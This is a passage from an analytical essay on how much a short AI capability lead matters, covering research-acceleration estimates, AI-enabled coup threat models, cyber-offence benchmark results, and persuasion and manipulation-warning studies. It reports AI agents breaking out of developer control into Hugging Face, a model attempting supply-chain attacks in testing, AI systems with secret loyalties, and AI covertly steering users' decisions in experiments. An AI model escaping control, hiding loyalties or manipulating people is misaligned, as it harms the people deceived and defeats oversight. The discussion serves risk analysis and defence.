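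The premise is much less certain for rival labs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index, so the public lead had changed again. Labs whose released models are this close may well have unreleased models that are close too, though nobody has compared those.

Even when the lag is known, its importance depends on the speed of progress. A common measure of ability is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, a system that is $\ell$ months ahead can handle tasks that are

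$$2^{\ell/d}$$

times as long. Buterin used a doubling time of seven months in 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, puts it at roughly four. Nobody has measured a doubling time of one month, which stands here for a period in which AI has sharply accelerated its own development.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Kokotajlo's hope) | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 8 times |
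| 4 months (minimum wait for Mythos Preview) | 1.5 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 6 months (Kokotajlo's fear) | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 64 times |
| 7 months (rough lag of open-weight models) | 2 times | 3.4 times | 128 times |

Suppose the leader's system can complete tasks that take a person 16 hours. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, a rival system six months behind can manage tasks of almost nine hours. If it doubles every four months, the rival can manage nearly six hours. In either case, the rival's owner could probably make up much of the difference by splitting up the work and supervising it more closely. But if it doubles every month, the rival system can manage only 15-minute tasks, and no amount of supervision would make the two comparable.

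So Kokotajlo and Davidson could both be right about six months, at different speeds of progress. Kokotajlo had in mind the period when AI is improving itself. A three-month lead with a doubling time of one month is a larger gap than a six-month lead at any doubling time seen so far.

Task length is only a rough measure of power, though. A longer horizon adds little if both sides can already do everything a contest requires, but a small difference can be decisive if the weaker side falls just short of the crucial task. Task length is also becoming harder to measure. According to Anthropic, METR found that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of METR's tests, which makes it hard to tell how fast the horizon is doubling now.

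### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The 64-fold gap becomes realistic only if AI greatly accelerates AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a direct measure of AI's part in the company's own research. It rates research tasks from AL0, where AI has no role, to AL5, where AI works with no human involved. At AL4 the AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

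That is fast change in six months, but the share measures who does the work and is weak evidence of how quickly it gets done. If AI takes over easy tasks while researchers still wait for experiments to finish, its share can rise a lot while the pace rises only a little. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that there is no standard method for such measurements, and that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of letting AI evaluate its own work.

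Anthropic's public estimate in August of how much AI had sped up its pace was more modest, at less than two times. METR's later figure of 1.9 is not directly comparable, because Anthropic compared its pace with a world in which it had no AI help, while METR compared it with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the increase to AI. On METR's numbers, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times the old rate without the additional AI help, so that help multiplied its pace by about 1.6. The full speed-up compared with no AI help is probably a bit higher, since AI was already helping somewhat in the earlier period.

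METR's overall estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. METR concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the change. It also cautioned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. Anthropic's researchers were still using the models mainly as assistants, though there were some signs that autonomous contributions could soon matter more.

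A lag that looks stable can grow without any sudden breakthrough if the leader keeps improving faster than its rival. Suppose a leader with a six-month lead improves at 1.9 times the old rate while its rival continues at the old rate. After a year, the leader is almost 17 months of old-rate progress ahead. Major labs are unlikely to stay at the old rate, because they use AI in their research too.

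Whether the acceleration could feed on itself is a separate question, and the most careful treatment of it is by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They model a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up even when the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. The condition is

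$$r \cdot \varepsilon_{R,C} \cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

Here $r$ is the return to research, estimated from how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. The term $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ measures how much capability rises when algorithms improve, and $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ measures how much research effort rises when capability increases.

The paper sets $r$ at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. It measures capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and sets $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ at 6.5, so tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. The condition then requires $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ to exceed about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must make AI research about 15 per cent more productive.

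They estimate the actual figure at around 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. The authors think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

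This is decent but not conclusive evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration was under way. The estimate is an average over a period in which the effect was rising, and the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's employees reported in October is weak evidence that the rise has continued. The threshold also depends on inputs that nobody outside the labs knows well. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic progress, measured across the whole process of building a model, runs at tenfold a year. Replacing threefold with tenfold and changing nothing else raises $r$ to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent estimate already exceeds. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would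 lower $r$ and make the condition harder to meet.

Researchers see several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of computing power for experiments, a lack of good data and diminishing returns as AI uses up the easy improvements. Two of them, in a note for METR (2026), found no overwhelming evidence for any of these and would not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

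If the threshold were crossed, rivals might not notice at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts the reproduction number from epidemiology, which is above one when each infected person infects more than one other. The equivalent for AI research compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above one, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. In this model, a lab can pass that point before its progress visibly speeds up, just as an epidemic can grow while cases are still few, and rapid progress can also happen without compounding. A rival that watched only the leader's published test scores could miss the moment when a six-month lag began to matter much more.

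Cunningham and colleagues write that labs with "relatively small gaps in technical skill" could end up with large gaps in power. They expect any early acceleration to come mostly in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics, while messier fields lag behind. If so, the leader would first pull away in hacking, where Davidson's argument about slow physical processes is least reassuring.

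### Exclusive access and coups

A small group may not need to defeat the rest of the world to seize power in one country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, do this. Coups today need many participants, and even a dictator depends on soldiers who follow orders and civil servants who turn up for work. Their refusal has long been an effective restraint, but AI that can do their jobs removes it.

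Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and warns that established democracies are vulnerable too. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways such AI raises the risk: an AI workforce could be loyal to the head of an institution instead of the institution itself, AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could have access to abilities that nobody else has.

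One lab can have exclusive access to the most capable AI because it is far ahead of the rest, but a handful of people within a lab can also have exclusive control of its best system. In that second case, the lab's own staff are less able to act as a check, which the argument about rival AIs overlooks. A chief executive could restrict the newest model to a small team for security reasons that sound reasonable, and most employees would then know little more about its use than the public does. Stix and colleagues describe a similar danger, in which rapid AI progress inside a company allows power to accumulate undetected and then disrupts democratic institutions, either gradually or abruptly.

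Davidson's warning about coups is compatible with his view that a six-month lag is tolerable, because the two concern takeovers of different speeds. An AI that tries to conquer the world with new factories and robot armies needs years, which gives others time to catch up. People who stage a coup take over an existing army and government, so the decisive part could last days. $T$ is then far shorter than any plausible lag, and a rival lab's comparable model helps only if someone with the authority to resist already has it and is using it.

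The models that labs had in 2026 probably fell well short of what the argument requires. Anthropic found no area of its own research in which Claude worked fully autonomously, and labs have tried harder to use AI for research than for any other work. A model that needs people to supervise it cannot replace an army's officers. Exclusive access to such a model still gives its holders better planning and better hacking tools than their opponents have, but they would need many accomplices, any of whom could refuse to help or reveal the plan.

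## How much does a one-generation lead decide in cyber attack and defence?

Hacking is the field where a short lead is most likely to be decisive, because an attack on software needs no factories or armies and can be over within hours. Outsiders have also measured models better in this field than in any other. In the most striking test so far, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into a well-protected simulated network, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released about eight weeks later, broke in on every run it completed. The gap between the two models was much smaller on a wide range of real software and devices. The simulated network also had nobody on duty to respond to the attack.

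### From a lead to odds

The usual way to turn a difference in strength into a chance of winning is the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If one player's rating is $\Delta$ points above another's, the formula predicts that the stronger player will take the share

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

of the points when they play each other, with a draw worth half a point to each. A 100-point lead gives about 64 per cent of the points, a 200-point lead 76 per cent and a 400-point lead 91 per cent. Every 400 points multiply the odds by ten.

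The same idea applies to tasks instead of opponents. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), scores models' hacking ability on a scale where 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model has an even chance, a model 400 points ahead succeeds 91 per cent of the time. If the weaker model succeeds only 1 per cent of the time, the stronger one succeeds about 9 per cent of the time. If the weaker model succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the stronger one has little left to gain. So a lead matters most for targets near the limit of what the weaker model can do.

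### Many attempts

A chess game ends after one result, but an attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

| Attempts | 30% chance each time | 3% chance each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3% |
| 10 | 97% | 26% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 95% |

On the Elo scale, the difference between an attacker with a 30 per cent chance of success and one with a 3 per cent chance is about 460 points, which would be a very large lead in chess. If both can retry, the stronger attacker needs 9 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success and the weaker needs 99, so the weaker attacker can make up the difference by trying about eleven times as often.

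Attempted cyber attacks with AI can be very cheap. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared prices for a long attack run of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 (from the Chinese lab Z.ai) and $1.19 with V4-Pro (from the Chinese lab DeepSeek). At those prices, 99 runs of V4-Pro cost less than $120, while nine runs of Opus 4.6 cost $765.

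But this arithmetic only works if attempts fail through bad luck. If a model lacks a necessary skill, its hundredth attempt will fail for the same reason as its first. Suppose a model's 3 per cent success rate is an average over 100 companies, three of which it can always break into and 97 of which it never can. Ten attempts on one company picked at random still have only a 3 per cent chance of success, but a criminal who doesn't care which company they break into can try all 100 and be sure of getting into three. Extra attempts therefore help an indiscriminate attacker much more than one who needs to get into a particular power station or ministry.

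Defenders who notice failed attempts change the picture again. Let $q$ be the chance that they detect a failed attempt and shut the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then only

$$\frac{p}{p + q(1-p)}.$$

If $q$ is one half, an attacker with a 30 per cent chance per attempt eventually succeeds 46 per cent of the time, and one with a 3 per cent chance succeeds about 6 per cent of the time. With unlimited retries and no penalty for failure, both would be almost certain to succeed. Alert defenders therefore make attacks less likely to work and restore the value of having the better model.

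### The 32-step network

AISI's best-known test of complete attacks is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network.

| Model | Date | Average steps completed | Runs finished |
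|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | by May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | June 2026 | 11 | – |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most capable US models | by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

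A dash marks a missing figure. The results for Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Those for GPT-5.5 and the later Mythos version come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The figures for Kimi K3, made by the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, and for the most capable US models come from CAISI's joint assessment with AISI.

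The jump from no finished runs to three in ten took about two months. Part of the reason is that a long chain of steps magnifies small improvements. If a model gets through each of 32 steps with probability $r$, it finishes the whole attack with probability $r^{32}$. That is about 1 per cent of runs when $r$ is 87 per cent, 27 per cent when $r$ is 96 per cent, and more than half when $r$ is 98 per cent. Real steps aren't equally hard, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones. GLM-5.2, for example, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. But the formula explains how a modest gain in skill can look like the sudden arrival of a new ability. The same effect helps defenders, because every extra barrier makes the chain longer. At 96 per cent per step, doubling the chain to 64 steps would cut the attacker's chance from 27 to about 7 per cent.

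AISI's tests of Mythos Preview suggest that a lab can make a model stronger after outsiders have measured it. A few weeks after testing the first version, AISI tested a newer one, which finished twice as many runs. Ten runs per version is a small sample, and two equally good versions would produce a split this uneven more than a third of the time. There is better evidence of improvement from Cooling Tower, a simulated network with industrial equipment, where the later version finished 3 of 10 runs and the first had never finished any. An outsider who relied on the April results would have underestimated Anthropic's model by May, although no new product had appeared.

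The Last Ones is an easy target because it has a route deliberately built in for the attacker to find, it has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had got inside.

### A network without a planted route

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from a much harder network called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separate areas for office work, administration and research, automatic protection on its machines, and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2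 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that building it took five months and that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

In one cybersecurity simulation, a one-generation lead was about as decisive as it could be. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, eight weeks before the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

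GPT-6.2 Astra, which came eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, could not improve on its predecessor's perfect success rate, but it made the attack much faster and cheaper. Its median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. A faster attack gives a network's owners less time to notice and react.

AISI listed many caveats. It had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. The simulated network was small and had no cloud services, which most real companies rely on. It also had no security team or AI system responding to the attack, one of Windows' built-in protections was off, and the software lacked the latest updates. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer,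 said the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

These caveats weaken conclusions about real companies much more than they weaken the comparison between models, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same network with the same flaws in its setup. But a string of failures can't show that Sol had no chance of success. A model with a one in five chance per run would fail twelve times in a row about 7 per cent of the time. If Sol's chance was close to that, an attacker could still have got in by running it more times.

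### Real software and devices

A single network can exaggerate the difference between two models if it is slightly too hard for one and just manageable for the other. For a broader comparison, the security company Irregular tested the same two models on 226 challenges involving real phones, databases, hosted services and networks. Under the rules described in Irregular's *FrontierCyber*, the systems keep their usual defences, nobody plants flaws in them, and the model gets no hint about where to look.

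Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of the challenges and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. This is equivalent to a lead of about 215 Elo points, enough to win about 78 per cent of the points in a chess match. That is a big advantage for eight weeks, but much smaller than the gap on Zero Energy, where one model never succeeded and the other always did. The advantage also varied with the type of challenge. Astra's success rate rose from Sol's 14 per cent to 63 per cent on challenges that Irregular had labelled easy, but only from 15 to 30 per cent on medium ones and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Sol had done slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the labels were a poor guide to what the models would find difficult.

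Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges, which Irregular calls Elite, and Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target. In one of its best results, Astra found a new flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. Against an ordinary installation, the attacker would have needed to find a second flaw to get through the sandbox.

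OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra's cyber risk as Critical and claims that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's testers saw Astra defeat the protections of a hardened operating-system kernel (the core that controls the machine) within 12 hours.

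The two assessments conflict less than they seem to. "Hardened" is a matter of degree, and a model can defeat one protected component without getting through every layer around it. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can either produce working attacks on many hardened systems or carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from a general instruction, so it can reach the threshold and still fail against the best-defended systems. Irregular's evidence about those systems is thin, because there were only seven Elite challenges. A model with a one-in-three chance of solving each would still fail all seven about 6 per cent of the time. It is reasonable to believe that strong defences still stopped Astra in most cases, but Irregular's results don't support much confidence that they would stop its successor.

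### The lag of open-weight models

An attacker without a lab's permission is likely to depend on open-weight models, whose safeguards anyone can remove. In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best of these trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 2026 range comes from two kinds of test. On short tasks that each test one skill, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On simulated networks it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI put more weight on the short tasks because it has many more of them.

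AISI also estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the leading model can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the lagging model can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, and AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate of the lag whether open-weight models would make a similar jump.

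Results from two Chinese models that came out soon afterwards are mixed. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones in July, one more than Opus 4.6 had managed five months earlier, and finished the attack once in ten runs. But on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known flaw into a working attack, CAISI found that it did not reach the most serious outcome on any of 41 flaws. The most capable US models reached it on an average of 20.

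The newer GLM-5.3, from August, shows the same split between finding flaws and exploiting them. It scored 84.5 per cent on a test of finding known flaws, slightly above Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4 per cent, against 78.0 for Mythos 5. These are Z.ai's own figures, so they deserve less trust than AISI's, but Z.ai has no obvious reason to exaggerate its model's weakness at building attacks. If the split is real, it helps defenders, who need to find flaws much more than to exploit them.

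Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to do safety work. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that only selected security partners had access to the model, under a tiered programme. Two weeks is much shorter than a lag of several months.

UK officials expect that in 2027 open-weight models may match the ability that beat Zero Energy, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. Adding 4 to 7 months to Astra's release in September 2026 gives January to April 2027. The estimate could easily be too early, given how far Kimi K3 was behind at building attacks. Defenders who have the closed models and use them keep a lead until open-weight models catch up. That lead doesn't protect them against a lab that attacks with its own internal model, or against a model that gets out of its developer's control, as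 happened when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Why defence could win in the end

The long-run case for defence in software is that developers can search for bugs before attackers can. Buterin argued in 2025 that once excellent bug-finding AI is widely available, developers will run it automatically on every change to a program and fix whatever it finds before release, so an attacker with the same tool would find nothing. He expected formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that code does what its specification requires, to help too. His evidence was a falling trend in the number of bugs per thousand lines of carefully written code. This is weak support, because the trend came from a survey he had an AI tool compile. He also acknowledged that he is more optimistic than the mainstream view among security experts.

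He expected some bugs to survive because people can't specify exactly what they want a program to do, and others to survive in unimportant software, where companies would rather use AI to write more code than safer code. He argued that neither kind applies to questions such as whether an attacker can take over the systems that keep people alive.

Suppose a program starts with 100 dangerous flaws, of which the developer's tool finds 60 and the attacker's tool finds 90. If the attacker's tool finds everything the developer's does, the attacker is left with 30 flaws after the developer's repairs. If both tools find the same 90, the attacker is left with none. But if the flaws one tool misses are unrelated to those the other misses, two tools that each find 90 still leave the attacker with 90 per cent of the 10 flaws the developer missed, which is 9, and one may be enough for an attack. Equal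 tools therefore protect the developer fully only if they miss the same flaws, or almost none. Developers can make their tools miss more of the same flaws by using the same models as attackers, which they can't do if the attacker's model is secret.

The advantage of searching first also applies only to new code, because both sides can already search the huge amount of software in use. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI's researchers used a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to search the Linux kernel for flaws. They built working attacks on more than five times as many flaws as a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the flaws were previously unknown, even though experts had been inspecting the code for years. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber and so has an interest in the result, and a longer search may explain some of the difference.

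This result is progress towards Buterin's endgame, because each flaw that defenders find and fix is gone for good. But it also suggests that the previous generation of models missed many flaws. Defence wins in the long run only once a better model stops finding much that the last one missed, and in November 2026 there was no sign of that yet for one of the most carefully inspected programs in the world.

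AI is also adding new flaws. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, cites a warning that AI-written code introduces vulnerabilities in over 10 per cent of cases. Buterin's developer would catch these before release, but a developer who uses AI to write code without paying to check it would be worse off than before.

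### What an attacker gains in the meantime

Buterin concedes that an attacker with an exclusive bug finder has a short-term advantage. It lasts until defenders get an equally good tool, use it to find the flaws, write repairs and get people to install them. If the lag is four months, the minimum wait for Mythos Preview, and the repairs take another two, every flaw the attacker found on the first day could stay usable for six months. Some of the damage lasts longer, because repairing a flaw does not remove an intruder who has already got in or undo the theft of data.

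If labs kept releasing stronger models every two or three months, as OpenAI did in the second half of 2026, and repairs took longer than that, defenders would still be fixing the vulnerabilities one model had found when the next one found more. An attacker with the newest model would always have unrepaired vulnerabilities to exploit. The speed of repair therefore matters as much as the lag. Haigh recommended that organisations deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, which is far from normal practice for a hospital or a small water company running old equipment.

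CSIS expects a period of severe vulnerability before AI defences are in place everywhere, and warns that attackers could move faster than defenders can under their established procedures. It reports that AI already speeds up monitoring and some repairs, but that the strongest results come from controlled tests and pilot projects. The evidence on AI attacks is limited too, since much of it comes from simulations with the safeguards turned off. But an attacker needs only a few successes to do great harm, while a defensive tool does little to protect the country until thousands of organisations have adopted it.

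### Attack against a defence that responds

The tests above mostly measure whether a model can get past fixed protections, but the balance-of-power argument depends on whether a defender whose model is slightly weaker than the attacker's could stop the attack by watching the network and reacting. No person or AI system responded to the attack in either of AISI's company networks, and Haigh noted that Zero Energy gives no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

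The most relevant result comes from a separate set of short challenges run by Irregular. GPT-6 Astra outdid GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking networks and exploiting flaws, but scored 52 per cent to Sol's 51 at evading detection. If that holds more generally, one generation made the attacker much better at breaking in but no better at hiding, so in the lockout formula $p$ rose and $q$ stayed about the same. However, the set has only 22 challenges, and attackers who finish sooner have less need to hide. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15 hours, which gives a security team on duty plenty of time to notice something, but its fastest lasted just over five hours and could have run entirely overnight, when the team might be off duty.

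AISI wrote in April 2026 that it planned tests on networks with live monitoring and real-time response. These tests would be most informative about the balance of power if an AI model also ran the defence, and if the attack were repeated against defending models two, four and seven months older than the attacker.

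## Does a one-generation lead decide contests outside software?

A lead of eight weeks made a huge difference against AISI's simulated network because almost everything an attacker does there is thinking and typing, which a better model does better and faster. Most other contests also involve work that a better model can't speed up much, such as growing cells, building equipment or training troops. If $I$ is the time a project's thinking takes, $W$ is the time its physical work takes, and a better model thinks $s$ times as fast, the whole project takes

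$$T = W + \frac{I}{s}.$$

If thinking takes up 11 months of a 12-month project, a model that thinks twice as fast cuts the project to 6.5 months. If thinking takes up only one month, the same model cuts it to 11.5 months, and even an infinitely fast model would need 11. This calculation is too simple, because a better model may also find a plan that needs less physical work, or produce a better result in the same time. But it shows why a short lead matters much more when intelligence is the bottleneck.

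### Persuasion

A better model seems to have a smaller advantage in persuasion than in hacking, even though neither needs physical materials. In experiments so far, AI has persuaded people much better than humans have, but one AI model hasn't persuaded them much better than another.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI and human attempts to persuade a total of 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The effect is how much further their ratings moved towards the position than those of a control group, who chatted with an AI about something non-political.

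| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The last row compares them with the AI in their second experiment only. Measured the same way, the gap before coaching was 6.0 points, so coaching may have helped a little, but the debaters' own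 improvement was not statistically significant.

In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children asked people to give the charity some of a real £1 bonus. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a non-political chat, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters. The limit also reduced its checkable claims from 37 per conversation to about 12, and the number of claims a persuader made was a very good predictor of persuasiveness, whether or not the claims were accurate. Since every modern chatbot writes quickly, a slightly weaker model has this advantage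 over humans too.

Differences between models are smaller. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for a model's initial training was associated with only 1.6 points more persuasion. Grok-3, which may have used about twelve times as much as GPT-4o, moved people by 9.1 points, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.8. An older version of GPT-4o, which the researchers treated as the same size, was 3.5 points less persuasive than the March version, so what a lab does after the initial training can matter more than a tenfold increase in scale.

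The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive. Choosing replies this way raised a small open-weight model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching the older GPT-4o. A lab that secretly trained an internal model to persuade could gain more than it would from a bigger model, but people with much weaker models could use the same technique to catch up.

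Model size had only a weak effect on how persuasive single written messages were. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, showed Americans messages from 24 models and found that the best commercial models of the time were not significantly more persuasive than a model with only 7 billion parameters. Larger models did better mostly because they stayed on topic and wrote coherently, which the best models already did perfectly.

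All these comparisons are between models available outside the labs, so an internal model might break the pattern. Even if it did, its effects would probably fade. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants in the 2026 study. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. The remaining 1.5-point advantage could swing a close election if an AI talked to most voters, but few people outside a paid experiment would spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a stranger.

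How many people a persuader can reach, and how often, probably matters more than how good its model is. A lab that wanted to sway a whole population with its best model would have to let that population talk to it, so the model would no longer be hidden. The lab could do more with its public chatbot, for example by deciding which positions the chatbot will argue for, a danger that Hackenburg and colleagues raise. But if the lab wanted to persuade only a handful of officials, its staff could use an unreleased model to prepare for those conversations without anyone else knowing.

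### Can a slightly weaker adviser protect the listener?

Buterin proposes giving each person "a slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer" on their side, ideally running on their own device, so that nobody faces a superhuman persuader alone. Researchers tested versions of this idea in 2026, though with ordinary models.

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make four decisions with an AI's help, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the AI secretly tried to steer them to a particular choice. Half of the participants also received private warnings from a second AI that read the conversation. The steering succeeded 65.4 per cent of the time without the warnings and 30.4 per cent with them. The steering model was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warnings came from its weaker predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

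They then tested advisers of different strengths in simulations in which AI models also played the people:

- no adviser: the persuader succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time
- a weak adviser: 13.5 per cent
- a middling adviser: 12.8 per cent
- an adviser as strong as the persuader: 10.8 per cent

The weak adviser gave almost 90 per cent as much protection as the strong one. That is good evidence for Buterin's claim that the adviser needn't be as strong as the persuader. One likely reason is that the listener already had the facts, so the adviser only had to notice that the persuader was steering the listener away from them.

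Advisers also raised false alarms. When the main AI was honest, a warning system made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to take the AI's good advice. The drop was 14.8 points in the simulations.

The form of the warning also matters. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of warning on 150 people. Only a simple alert at the moment of manipulation clearly helped, reducing the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7 to 53.7 per cent. Neither briefing people beforehand nor making them write a response to each alert helped significantly. With about 30 people per group, the study could easily have missed smaller benefits.

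Neither study provides much evidence about a persuader far stronger than today's. The persuaders were standard models following instructions, not models trained to get past an adviser. The decisions also had fairly clear right answers, which many political questions lack. However, the 2025 persuasion study found that the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which gives an adviser more errors to catch.

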